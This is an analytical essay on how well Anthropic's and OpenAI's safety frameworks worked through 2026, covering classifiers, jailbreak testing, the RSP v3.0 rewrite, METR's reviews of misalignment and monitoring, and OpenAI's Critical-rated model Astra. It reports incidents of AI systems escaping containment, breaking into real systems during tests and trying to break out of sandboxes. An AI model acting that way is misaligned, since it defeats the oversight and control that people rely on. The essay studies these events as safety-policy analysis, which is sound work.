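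Anthropic's decision to put ASL-3 protection on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4 also suggests that its written policy influenced its safeguards. A company that wanted the classifiers mainly for publicity would have had little reason to distinguish between the two models. But a careful company with no written policy might have made the same decision, since Opus 4 was the more capable model.

The best way to tell whether the early commitments improved testing and safeguards would be to compare similar companies with and without frameworks. The closest evidence is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which draws on government tests of more than 30 systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model for biological misuse, using a publicly known method, and more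 than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, using a new method. Some other recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

AISI attributes the differences between companies' defences mostly to how much effort each company put into them. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so Anthropic's progress doesn't seem to be a by-product of better models. But AISI doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether those with strong frameworks had the strong defences. Even with the names, a comparison could mislead, because a company that already cares about misuse is more likely both to adopt a framework early and to build good safeguards. A company that publishes its model weights also has a reason to avoid strict commitments, since anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the classifiers.

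A comparison within one company would avoid some of this problem. AISI found that the same model could be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds. Frameworks could explain the difference, since they single out biological weapons and mostly ignore everyday misuse. But AISI offers another explanation, that companies can more easily block a subject with few harmless uses. To tell these explanations apart, AISI could publish how long each kind of jailbreak took before and after a company's biology threshold required new safeguards. If frameworks matter, biological jailbreaks should start taking much longer at that point, while jailbreaks for subjects outside the framework should not.

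Even if the policy did lead Anthropic to build the classifiers, Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that they were the best use of the effort. They also protect only Claude, so an attacker whom Anthropic blocks can try another company's model. But AISI argues that strong defences on the best models gain time before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. In late 2025 it estimated that the best freely available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

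### Controls on outgoing data

The ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect model weights from theft, had a more doubtful effect. Anthropic put much of its effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The controls work because the weights of a large model are very big. Two terabytes of weights would take about half an hour to steal at a gigabyte per second, but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which would give the company time to notice.

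When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it called these controls "preliminary" and said it expected to reach low enough limits on outbound data only "over time". So at the deadline, the controls didn't yet provide the protection they were meant to. But they had already helped Anthropic detect and respond to intrusions, because setting any limit required it to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also saw them as preparation in case it later had to keep its weights on an isolated network.

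Karnofsky calls the result a mixture of success and failure. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, which was good, and that the egress controls were a reasonable bet. But he thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard without those controls, if the standard is read to exclude skilled employees with access to the weights. If he is right, the company put a lot of work into something its policy didn't strictly require, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security. Confusion over what the standard called for is a likely cause.

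The policy probably deserves less credit for many of the other measures. Anthropic listed more than 100 new controls, but described most of those it explained as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It had written publicly about one of them, a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, in July 2023, two months before it published its first policy. A fast-growing company with large business customers would probably have adopted many such measures anyway. Anthropic considered egress limits more unusual and experimental, so they are the control that the policy most likely caused, but also the one whose value is least certain.

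The policy also led Anthropic to expect that 5% to 10% of its employees would work on security. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. The target may have led Anthropic to hire more security staff or to count them more generously, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The safeguards report

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had to explain to its board why it thought its safeguards were sufficient, and it published a redacted version of the explanation. There, it interpreted "robust" to mean that it must put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, but rejected the view that it had to block every route or achieve perfect protection.

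Critics of vague standards fear this kind of self-serving flexibility, but the report also gave them a prediction to test. Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because an attacker would need help for weeks or months, and because jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. Its optimism rested partly on an experiment in which it trained a new classifier on variations of known attacks in 30 to 40 minutes, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Deploying a new classifier could take days, however, and Anthropic was slower to fix privately reported jailbreaks than it had hoped.

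Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says writing it showed staff where their defences were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. This modest pressure influenced everyday decisions that no capability threshold would cover. Without the policy, Anthropic might still have written an internal security review, but it would have had much less reason to publish one.

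The safeguards report didn't prevent a serious lapse. Anthropic had promised to test whether its protections were consistent across its products. But The Next Web reported that for eleven months the company ran its contractors' 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off, though these chats may not have counted as a product. Outsiders learned of the lapse from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, a successor to the safeguards report. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but he said he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it didn't have to.

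### Did frameworks lead to more testing?

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities far more than they did in early 2023, but much of that growth would probably have happened without the early commitments. AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework. OpenAI's testers reportedly even had much less time with some of its 2025 models than with GPT-4, which it released nine months before publishing its framework.

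Adopting a framework didn't guarantee any particular kind of test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds about helping beginners, but only Anthropic appears to have run a weapons-planning trial with human participants.

The frameworks seem to have had more effect on what companies did with test results. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. The model was still far enough below the threshold to need no new protection, but Anthropic concluded that later models might soon reach it. It began preparing ASL-3 protection for its next top model, released about three months later. A company without a threshold could have run the same tests and published the scores in a model card without having to decide what safeguards the model needed. Karnofsky counts this link between scores, admitted risk and stronger safeguards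 as one of the policies' successes.

### Other companies and the law

Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging other companies and governments to act. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", that some companies now use classifiers against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim, since OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. But the idea came from METR, and another company might have gone first if Anthropic had not, though perhaps with weaker promises for the rest to copy.

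The spread of these safeguards suggests that frameworks played some part. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, in which a filter that needs little compute passes conversations about biology to a more compute-intensive classifier. Its framework required sufficient safeguards for models rated High in biology. Two companies with similar triggers therefore adopted similar defences, but they also faced the same threat and could read each other's research, so they might have done so without any triggers.

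Lawmakers copied the form of the frameworks more than their content. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising regulation consists of requiring companies to have such a policy, but that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, officials are much more willing to require what companies already do. If so, the early adopters helped by showing that a company could publish a framework without great difficulty. Without their example, lawmakers might have passed stricter laws, such as a licensing system, or none at all, and no comparable case shows which. The new laws will also make it harder to learn what frameworks do, because fewer large developers without one will remain for comparison.

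### What produced the gains?

If Anthropic built its classifiers because it could not otherwise release its best models, loosening that requirement could mean it doesn't build the next comparable safeguard. If it built them because it had a clear, achievable public goal, it could revise its deadlines and penalties and keep the benefit. The ASL-3 commitment included both the requirement and the goal, so we can't tell from it alone which explanation is right, but other commitments had only one of the two.

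| Commitment | Clear and reachable goal? | Fixed consequence for missing it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, no release | In place for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 safeguards | No | Yes, a likely pause | Little focused preparation, by Karnofsky's account |
| The Seoul promise to publish a framework | Yes | No | Eight of 20 companies had not done so by late 2025 |
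| Anthropic's 2026 goal for finding jailbreaks | Yes | No | Met almost three months early |

The ASL-4 case suggests that a severe consequence achieves little when nobody knows how to reach the goal. The two goals without a fixed consequence had opposite results, probably because of who was pursuing them. Anthropic has staff who would be embarrassed to miss a safety target and managers who would be annoyed, while some of the companies that signed at Seoul evidently felt little embarrassment. Karnofsky accepts that policies like these depend on some people inside the company taking them seriously. He also concedes that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training, but hopes that more specific and realistic goals will make up for it.

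A fixed requirement also gives a company more reason to make its safeguards cheaper than if it were free to switch them off. Companies can easily miss this advantage when deciding whether to loosen a requirement. In January 2025, the classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, which would have been good evidence for anyone arguing that the ASL-3 standard was disproportionate. Anthropic kept the standard, so every improvement in efficiency saved it money, and a year later the extra cost was about 1%.

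A high cost in the first year is therefore a poor reason to drop a safeguard that engineers know how to improve. It is a better reason when nobody has a plausible way to build the safeguard, as Karnofsky believes was true of protection against state hackers. A company can usually replace a bad test or clarify a confusing standard without losing the pressure to do the work. If it also removes the rule that a model can't go ahead until its safeguards are ready, it is relying on its staff to keep caring as much as they did, which new management or a closer race with a rival could change.

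## Was Anthropic's 2026 rewrite a correction or a retreat?

Anthropic removed that rule on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defended the rewrite by saying it had always planned the policy as a living document. This revision is the fullest test of that defence because Anthropic changed its thresholds, safeguards and the consequences of falling short all at once, and explained the changes at length.

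### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Under the old policy, Anthropic implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. Anthropic also abandoned its system of AI Safety Levels, which had extended two steps beyond its current models, and now specifies safeguards only for the next step. This second change matters less than it may seem because, as Williams and Freund note, the company had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

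The removed commitment that matters most in practice concerns the theft of model weights. RAND grades weight security on a scale up to SL5, and SL4 is roughly the level needed to stop hackers working for a state. Anthropic had committed to that kind of protection for its most dangerous future models. It now recommends SL4 for the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with a mention of cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. The policy gives no reason. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to end in catastrophe.

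Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its channel for staff to report breaches, and its yearly outside check on procedure.

Most of the additions are duties to publish. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering every model it has released and any unreleased model it judges significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. In each report, it must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify that risk. It must admit when its models pose significant risk, even if rivals' models would pose much the same risk. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

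The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It must get outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold.

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic commits to do when its rivals are less careful. The old promise to pause already had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund describe the old arrangement as starting with a high level of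 protection and allowing exceptions, while the new one starts low and rises if other developers raise theirs.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy, for the most dangerous models | New policy, for the most dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Full safeguards, or pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Full safeguards, or pause | Match them, delaying if necessary |
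| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its own and press for regulation | Its own minimum safeguards |
| It can't tell | Full safeguards, or pause | Its own minimum safeguards |

The last row will probably apply most often, because Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Karnofsky thinks the clauses about rivals have little upside and little downside. That is a fair description, but the old policy required much more of Anthropic when it was in doubt.

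### Which reasons came from experience?

The argument that Anthropic knew too little when it wrote the policy justifies a change only if Anthropic learned something from applying the policy that it couldn't have known earlier. Some of the reasons given for the rewrite meet that condition. Anthropic says that its thresholds proved ambiguous and that the 2025 safeguards report and reachable targets proved useful. Karnofsky adds that the people judging the risk were under pressure.

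The other reasons concern politics and competition. Anthropic wrote in February that government action had moved slowly and that policymakers were putting competitiveness and growth first. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the new approach to this "collective action problem" but concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so the main reason it gives for its largest change is a forecast.

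Karnofsky, who puts design flaws first among the reasons for the rewrite, writes that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time. If so, Anthropic did not learn about them by running the policy. It had also already allowed for reckless rivals in the first exception it wrote, in 2023.

| Change | Main reason given | Learned by applying the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for safety in place of lists of controls | Lists for future models were too rigid | Mostly |
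| Risk Reports | The 2025 safeguards report was useful | Yes |
| Roadmap of reachable goals | Such goals had worked for ASL-3 | Partly, from one main success |
| No promise to pause | Rivals would continue, and tests can't prove danger | Only the part about tests |
| State-level security as a recommendation | One company can't reach it in time | Mostly not, since critics and Karnofsky already doubted it |

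The ambiguity of the tests supports removing the promise to pause only in combination with Anthropic's judgement about competition. A company that can't prove danger would probably persuade nobody by pausing alone, but this matters only if its rivals carry on. If they had all made the same promise, Anthropic would have had no need to persuade them, and doubt alone would have been a poor reason to drop a pause it had designed for cases of doubt.

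Its evidence on security is also weaker than it looks. It quoted a RAND finding that such security isn't currently possible, but that finding refers to SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic moved SL4 into its recommendations, not SL5. Karnofsky may still be right that state-proof security was out of reach without something like a pause, but the RAND quotation doesn't establish that.

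Anthropic could have added most of the new duties without dropping the old promise. Karnofsky argues that the Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy, because teams need to know whether to work on what is achievable or on whatever would make the risk very low. That is a real conflict for those setting priorities. He concedes that Risk Reports conflict less with the old policy, though he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted them. On 10 February, while the old policy was still in force, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March, although no version of the policy required a review.

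### A friendly assessment and some hostile ones

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the text. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they came to value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, partly because no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

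They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, said why, and offered something in return. They prefer the third option to keeping commitments "that won't be followed in practice".

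This is a good argument for candour, but it doesn't show that the promise was badly designed. It assumes that Anthropic would have broken the promise, which is what worries the critics. The three options also leave out a narrower promise to halt if Anthropic failed to maintain the safeguards it still guarantees. Williams and Freund themselves say it is unclear whether the company would pause in that case. They suggest other commitments that would have placed little burden on the company, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

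In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new text contains "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and that "They decide what is a good argument." He accepts that nobody can know every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any.

Mowshowitz goes slightly too far. Anthropic has firmly committed to the ASL-3 protections, and a release without them would break that commitment. His criticism applies best to the dangers that Anthropic ranks highest, misaligned systems and automated research. For these, the company mainly promises to monitor, report and pursue its Roadmap.

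On LessWrong, Habryka and others objected that Anthropic had presented its promise as firm and was now treating it as a statement of current intentions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but he doesn't accept that it should therefore have kept the promise. He always thought of the first policy as a "v1", and he says critics had turned it into a "sacred cow".

Other readers asked why Anthropic had to go first, since rivals might take the change as permission to loosen their own policies. Karnofsky replies that he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other. He also thinks the old promise harmed companies that care about safety by distorting their planning, and was useless for those that don't, because they would abandon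 it when it became burdensome.

Karnofsky rejected the idea of waiting and then openly invoking the exception. Some people had hoped this would cause productive public alarm, but he expected no alarm and feared that other developers would learn that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they are inconvenient. Critics draw the same lesson from the rewrite itself. His reply depends on readers seeing a difference between a company that explains a change early and one that claims an emergency late. Some do, including Williams and Freund.

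One reader who had expected the weakening was sadder about Karnofsky's attitude to regulation, which seemed to them to shirk responsibility. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push hard for it, and that in March its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument implied. Anthropic has since done more. By July it believed it had met one of its Roadmap goals with its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments. In October it promised a proposal on giving independent evaluators access to AI companies, due on 15 December, and a framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due a month later.

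Anthropic's rewrite ties its stronger commitments to what competitors do, and no clause restores the old promise if the politics change. Yet a promise dropped because governments are inactive might be expected to return when they act. In June, four months after Anthropic described an anti-regulatory climate, the Trump administration ordered federal screening of selected models.

### Four amendments

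Anthropic has amended version 3.0 four times, and its changes to oversight have mostly tightened the policy. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and the right to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose each redaction, which it was already doing.

Two of the July changes loosened the rules on Risk Reports. Fewer employees now have to see the full text, and a report can describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it added the 30-day allowance because last-minute changes made a thorough report harder to finish. That is a small, believable lesson from practice, the kind the living-document argument was meant to cover.

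The changes to thresholds mostly made them harder to cross. When Anthropic narrowed the automated-research threshold in July, it also postponed the point at which it must accept an outside reviewer.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. This freedom matters in practice, since in November the company held back the general release of new advanced models.

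### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and archives old goals with their original wording. This makes the Roadmap easier to audit than most of the frameworks. The table lists the goals that Anthropic had closed by 19 October, with the outcomes it reports in *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
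| Study how to improve safety by changing how long it keeps customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met as of 8 July |
| List what isolated networks would need, with costs | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
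| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |

The record is good, though the first two goals were easy and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting them. The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions against three generations of classifiers and compared each of the 24 results with the best human attempt. The system beat the human attempt in 23 cases and tied in one, and it took a day or two, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic designed the comparison and has not yet published the details.

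The isolated-network project shows the advantage of a goal whose deadline can change. In May, Anthropic postponed the project by four and a half months to put more people on a broad effort to fix ordinary security weaknesses. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy drew effort away from this kind of work. A binding deadline would have made the switch harder. Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the original date and gave a reason that outsiders can judge.

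The same project also shows that a judgement of infeasibility can quickly become outdated. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". This doesn't refute the May view, since running a model on an isolated network is much easier than doing all research there, but it is a reason not to drop a hard requirement because of an early estimate.

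Anthropic fell short most clearly on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. (This is separate from the lists used to train its classifiers.) Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution and to test its arguments for the models' good behaviour thoroughly, for example by seeing whether its methods could expose models it had deliberately made misaligned. It sensibly stopped doing the data checks routinely because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. But it also admitted that it had not tested its arguments as extensively as it intended, and gave no comparable finding to explain why.

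Anthropic retired the alignment goal 18 days after its deadline, while it reflects on which alignment goals are most effective. It still promises to keep the published constitution up to date, but the Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas. Anthropic had said it would strive not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't meet it, and retiring this one comes close to doing that.

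The Roadmap is also out of date in places. In October, it still contained a passage dated 22 February that called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low", although Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low" in August.

### What the Risk Reports revealed

The August Risk Report came out ten days before the six-month limit. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading for security specialists of the 186-page document, Anthropic raised its risk ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons, two of the four threats it assesses. The February rating for those weapons had been too favourable because of the unfiltered contractor chats.

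Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic has since raised two ratings and disclosed an embarrassing lapse, which is evidence for his prediction. But no rating went above "low". Anthropic will face a harder test when it has to write that the risk is high and explain why it is continuing.

Outside scrutiny has also helped Anthropic find problems it had missed. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity but missed a batch. It found the missing records, and a fourth break-in, while collecting material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million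 records and found nothing else as serious.

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports although no rule yet requires it. METR (2026) criticised the first report's argument about automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is a modest answer to Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic judges its own arguments, since it gives an outsider some influence over the text.

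The most revealing review, published on 20 October, concerned misalignment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had based its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities (the skill to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had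 withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If they are right, Anthropic's case will weaken as its models improve, even if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic partly expects this. Its policy allows an early argument to rely heavily on what models can't do, but later calls for monitoring, restrictions and evidence of good intentions. METR's doubts are about those later parts of the argument, and Anthropic had retired its alignment goal the day before the review appeared.

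Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic didn't block publication or remove anything, but its power to veto publication falls short of its own policy, under which formal reviewers can publish anything except confidential information.

METR had more access in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company supplied extensive private data and let the evaluators state their main conclusions freely, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check only part of METR's reasoning. So competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise to pause, also limits the transparency it offered in exchange.

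In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The 2024 rule would have counted that uncertainty against Anthropic, whereas under version 3.4 even an outside review is not compulsory until Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold.

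## What happened when the old commitments came due in 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had declared that any model had crossed its most demanding thresholds. OpenAI did not, and in August 2026 one of its models came close to a Critical rating for cybersecurity, which the company had first defined in December 2023. Critical is the highest rating in OpenAI's framework and restricts development as well as release.

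OpenAI had some warning. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their scores on a hacking exercise from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was already planning as though every new model could reach High cybersecurity risk, the level below Critical. It released its first model treated as High in February 2026, and six months later it had a model that might qualify as Critical.

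### From "cannot rule out" to a second pause

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of tests and expert judgement, and announced it the next day. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

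On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of other work on Astra. OpenAI had also widened its monitoring. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. It also said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together.

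OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had already restarted the large run on 28 August, and it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It took OpenAI 26 days to go from doubt about the rating to deciding that it could release the model.

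On 25 September OpenAI announced a broader pause. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an escape on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) made the pause look connected to a separate matter, because it reported the pause alongside OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to have to pause again.

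### What OpenAI had written in advance

OpenAI revised the Critical cyber rating once before it applied it, in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One way to reach Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", without human help | Do the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| The other way | Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | The same |
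| Limit on development | Develop further only if safeguards bring the risk back to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Evidence about the model's behaviour | "Dependable evidence" that it will not start Critical-level tasks unless told to | A general aim of withstanding misaligned models |
| Detail about safeguards | A few examples | Long lists, but only for High |

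The change to the first row probably mattered. When OpenAI explained the rating, it paraphrased the 2025 wording, describing a model that could find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems. Nobody could have shown that Astra could do this to all software, so under the 2023 text OpenAI would have had to rely on the other route or argue about the word "all". An early reader had hoped, in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, that the company would lower its thresholds in the finished version. In this case it did, which made the commitment easier to trigger, and the lower threshold was the one that led it to act.

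The 2023 limit on development had a flaw that would have been serious by 2026. OpenAI planned to check whether safeguards had reduced the risk by repeating its tests on the model with those safeguards in place, a method it dropped in 2025. A model could score well on those tests just by refusing. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, so under the old method it might have scored as safe enough to develop further. Keeping the 2023 text unchanged would therefore not have been the cautious choice.

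But the revision also dropped a useful 2023 clause about a model's behaviour. That clause closely matched the problem of 2026, when part of the worry about Astra was that it might attack systems nobody had told it to attack. The 2025 text no longer named evidence about such behaviour as a condition, but OpenAI produced some anyway. It built tests in which a model could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

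The main thing OpenAI had postponed at the Critical level was describing the safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one, but it did not update it. In May 2026, OpenAI published its separate framework for regulators and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. When Astra arrived, nearly 16 months after the revision, the entry for Critical cyber models still said only that OpenAI would halt until it had specified the safeguards.

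OpenAI wrote the standard while it was applying it. The rule requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI was already defining stricter controls while it was still unsure about the rating, and some Astra training continued under them. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards sufficient, so a complete halt may never have been required. Adding controls before confirming the rating was stricter than waiting for proof, but it also let OpenAI decide what was enough when it already had an unreleased model, which a commitment written in advance is supposed to prevent.

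The first real trial of the new controls gave mixed results. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape and reviewers received it three minutes later, well inside the 30-minute target, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. But the model had still got out, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Standards that a company drafts in a few weeks are likely to have gaps like this, and an earlier draft would at least have given it time to look for them.

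### Has OpenAI published the new framework?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the end of November. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It called full safety cases an aspiration and expected its guidelines to change. Early in November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new framework.

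OpenAI's latest proposal, published on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, called for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI did not define the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is much the same reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause.

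More than three months after promising a rewrite, OpenAI was still working under a framework it considered incomplete. It may be right to take its time, since a version written during the August emergency would have missed whatever the company learned from the September escape. But OpenAI had from April 2025 to August 2026 to write the missing part without any emergency, and its own rising test scores gave it a reason to start.

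### Which steps did the threshold cause?

Astra played no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI was dealing with that security failure and a threshold at almost the same time, and press accounts often treated its response as one event. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presented the pause as a response to the escape, but OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI's own posts make it possible to separate most of the steps.

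| Step | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped research work in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools, then restored it piece by piece | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Both developments in August, mainly the incident in September |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | The possible Critical rating |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | The possible Critical rating |
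| Held back its largest run until 28 August | Both |
| Delayed Astra's release and limited its hacking abilities | The Critical rating, with lessons from the incident |
| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September | A new escape |

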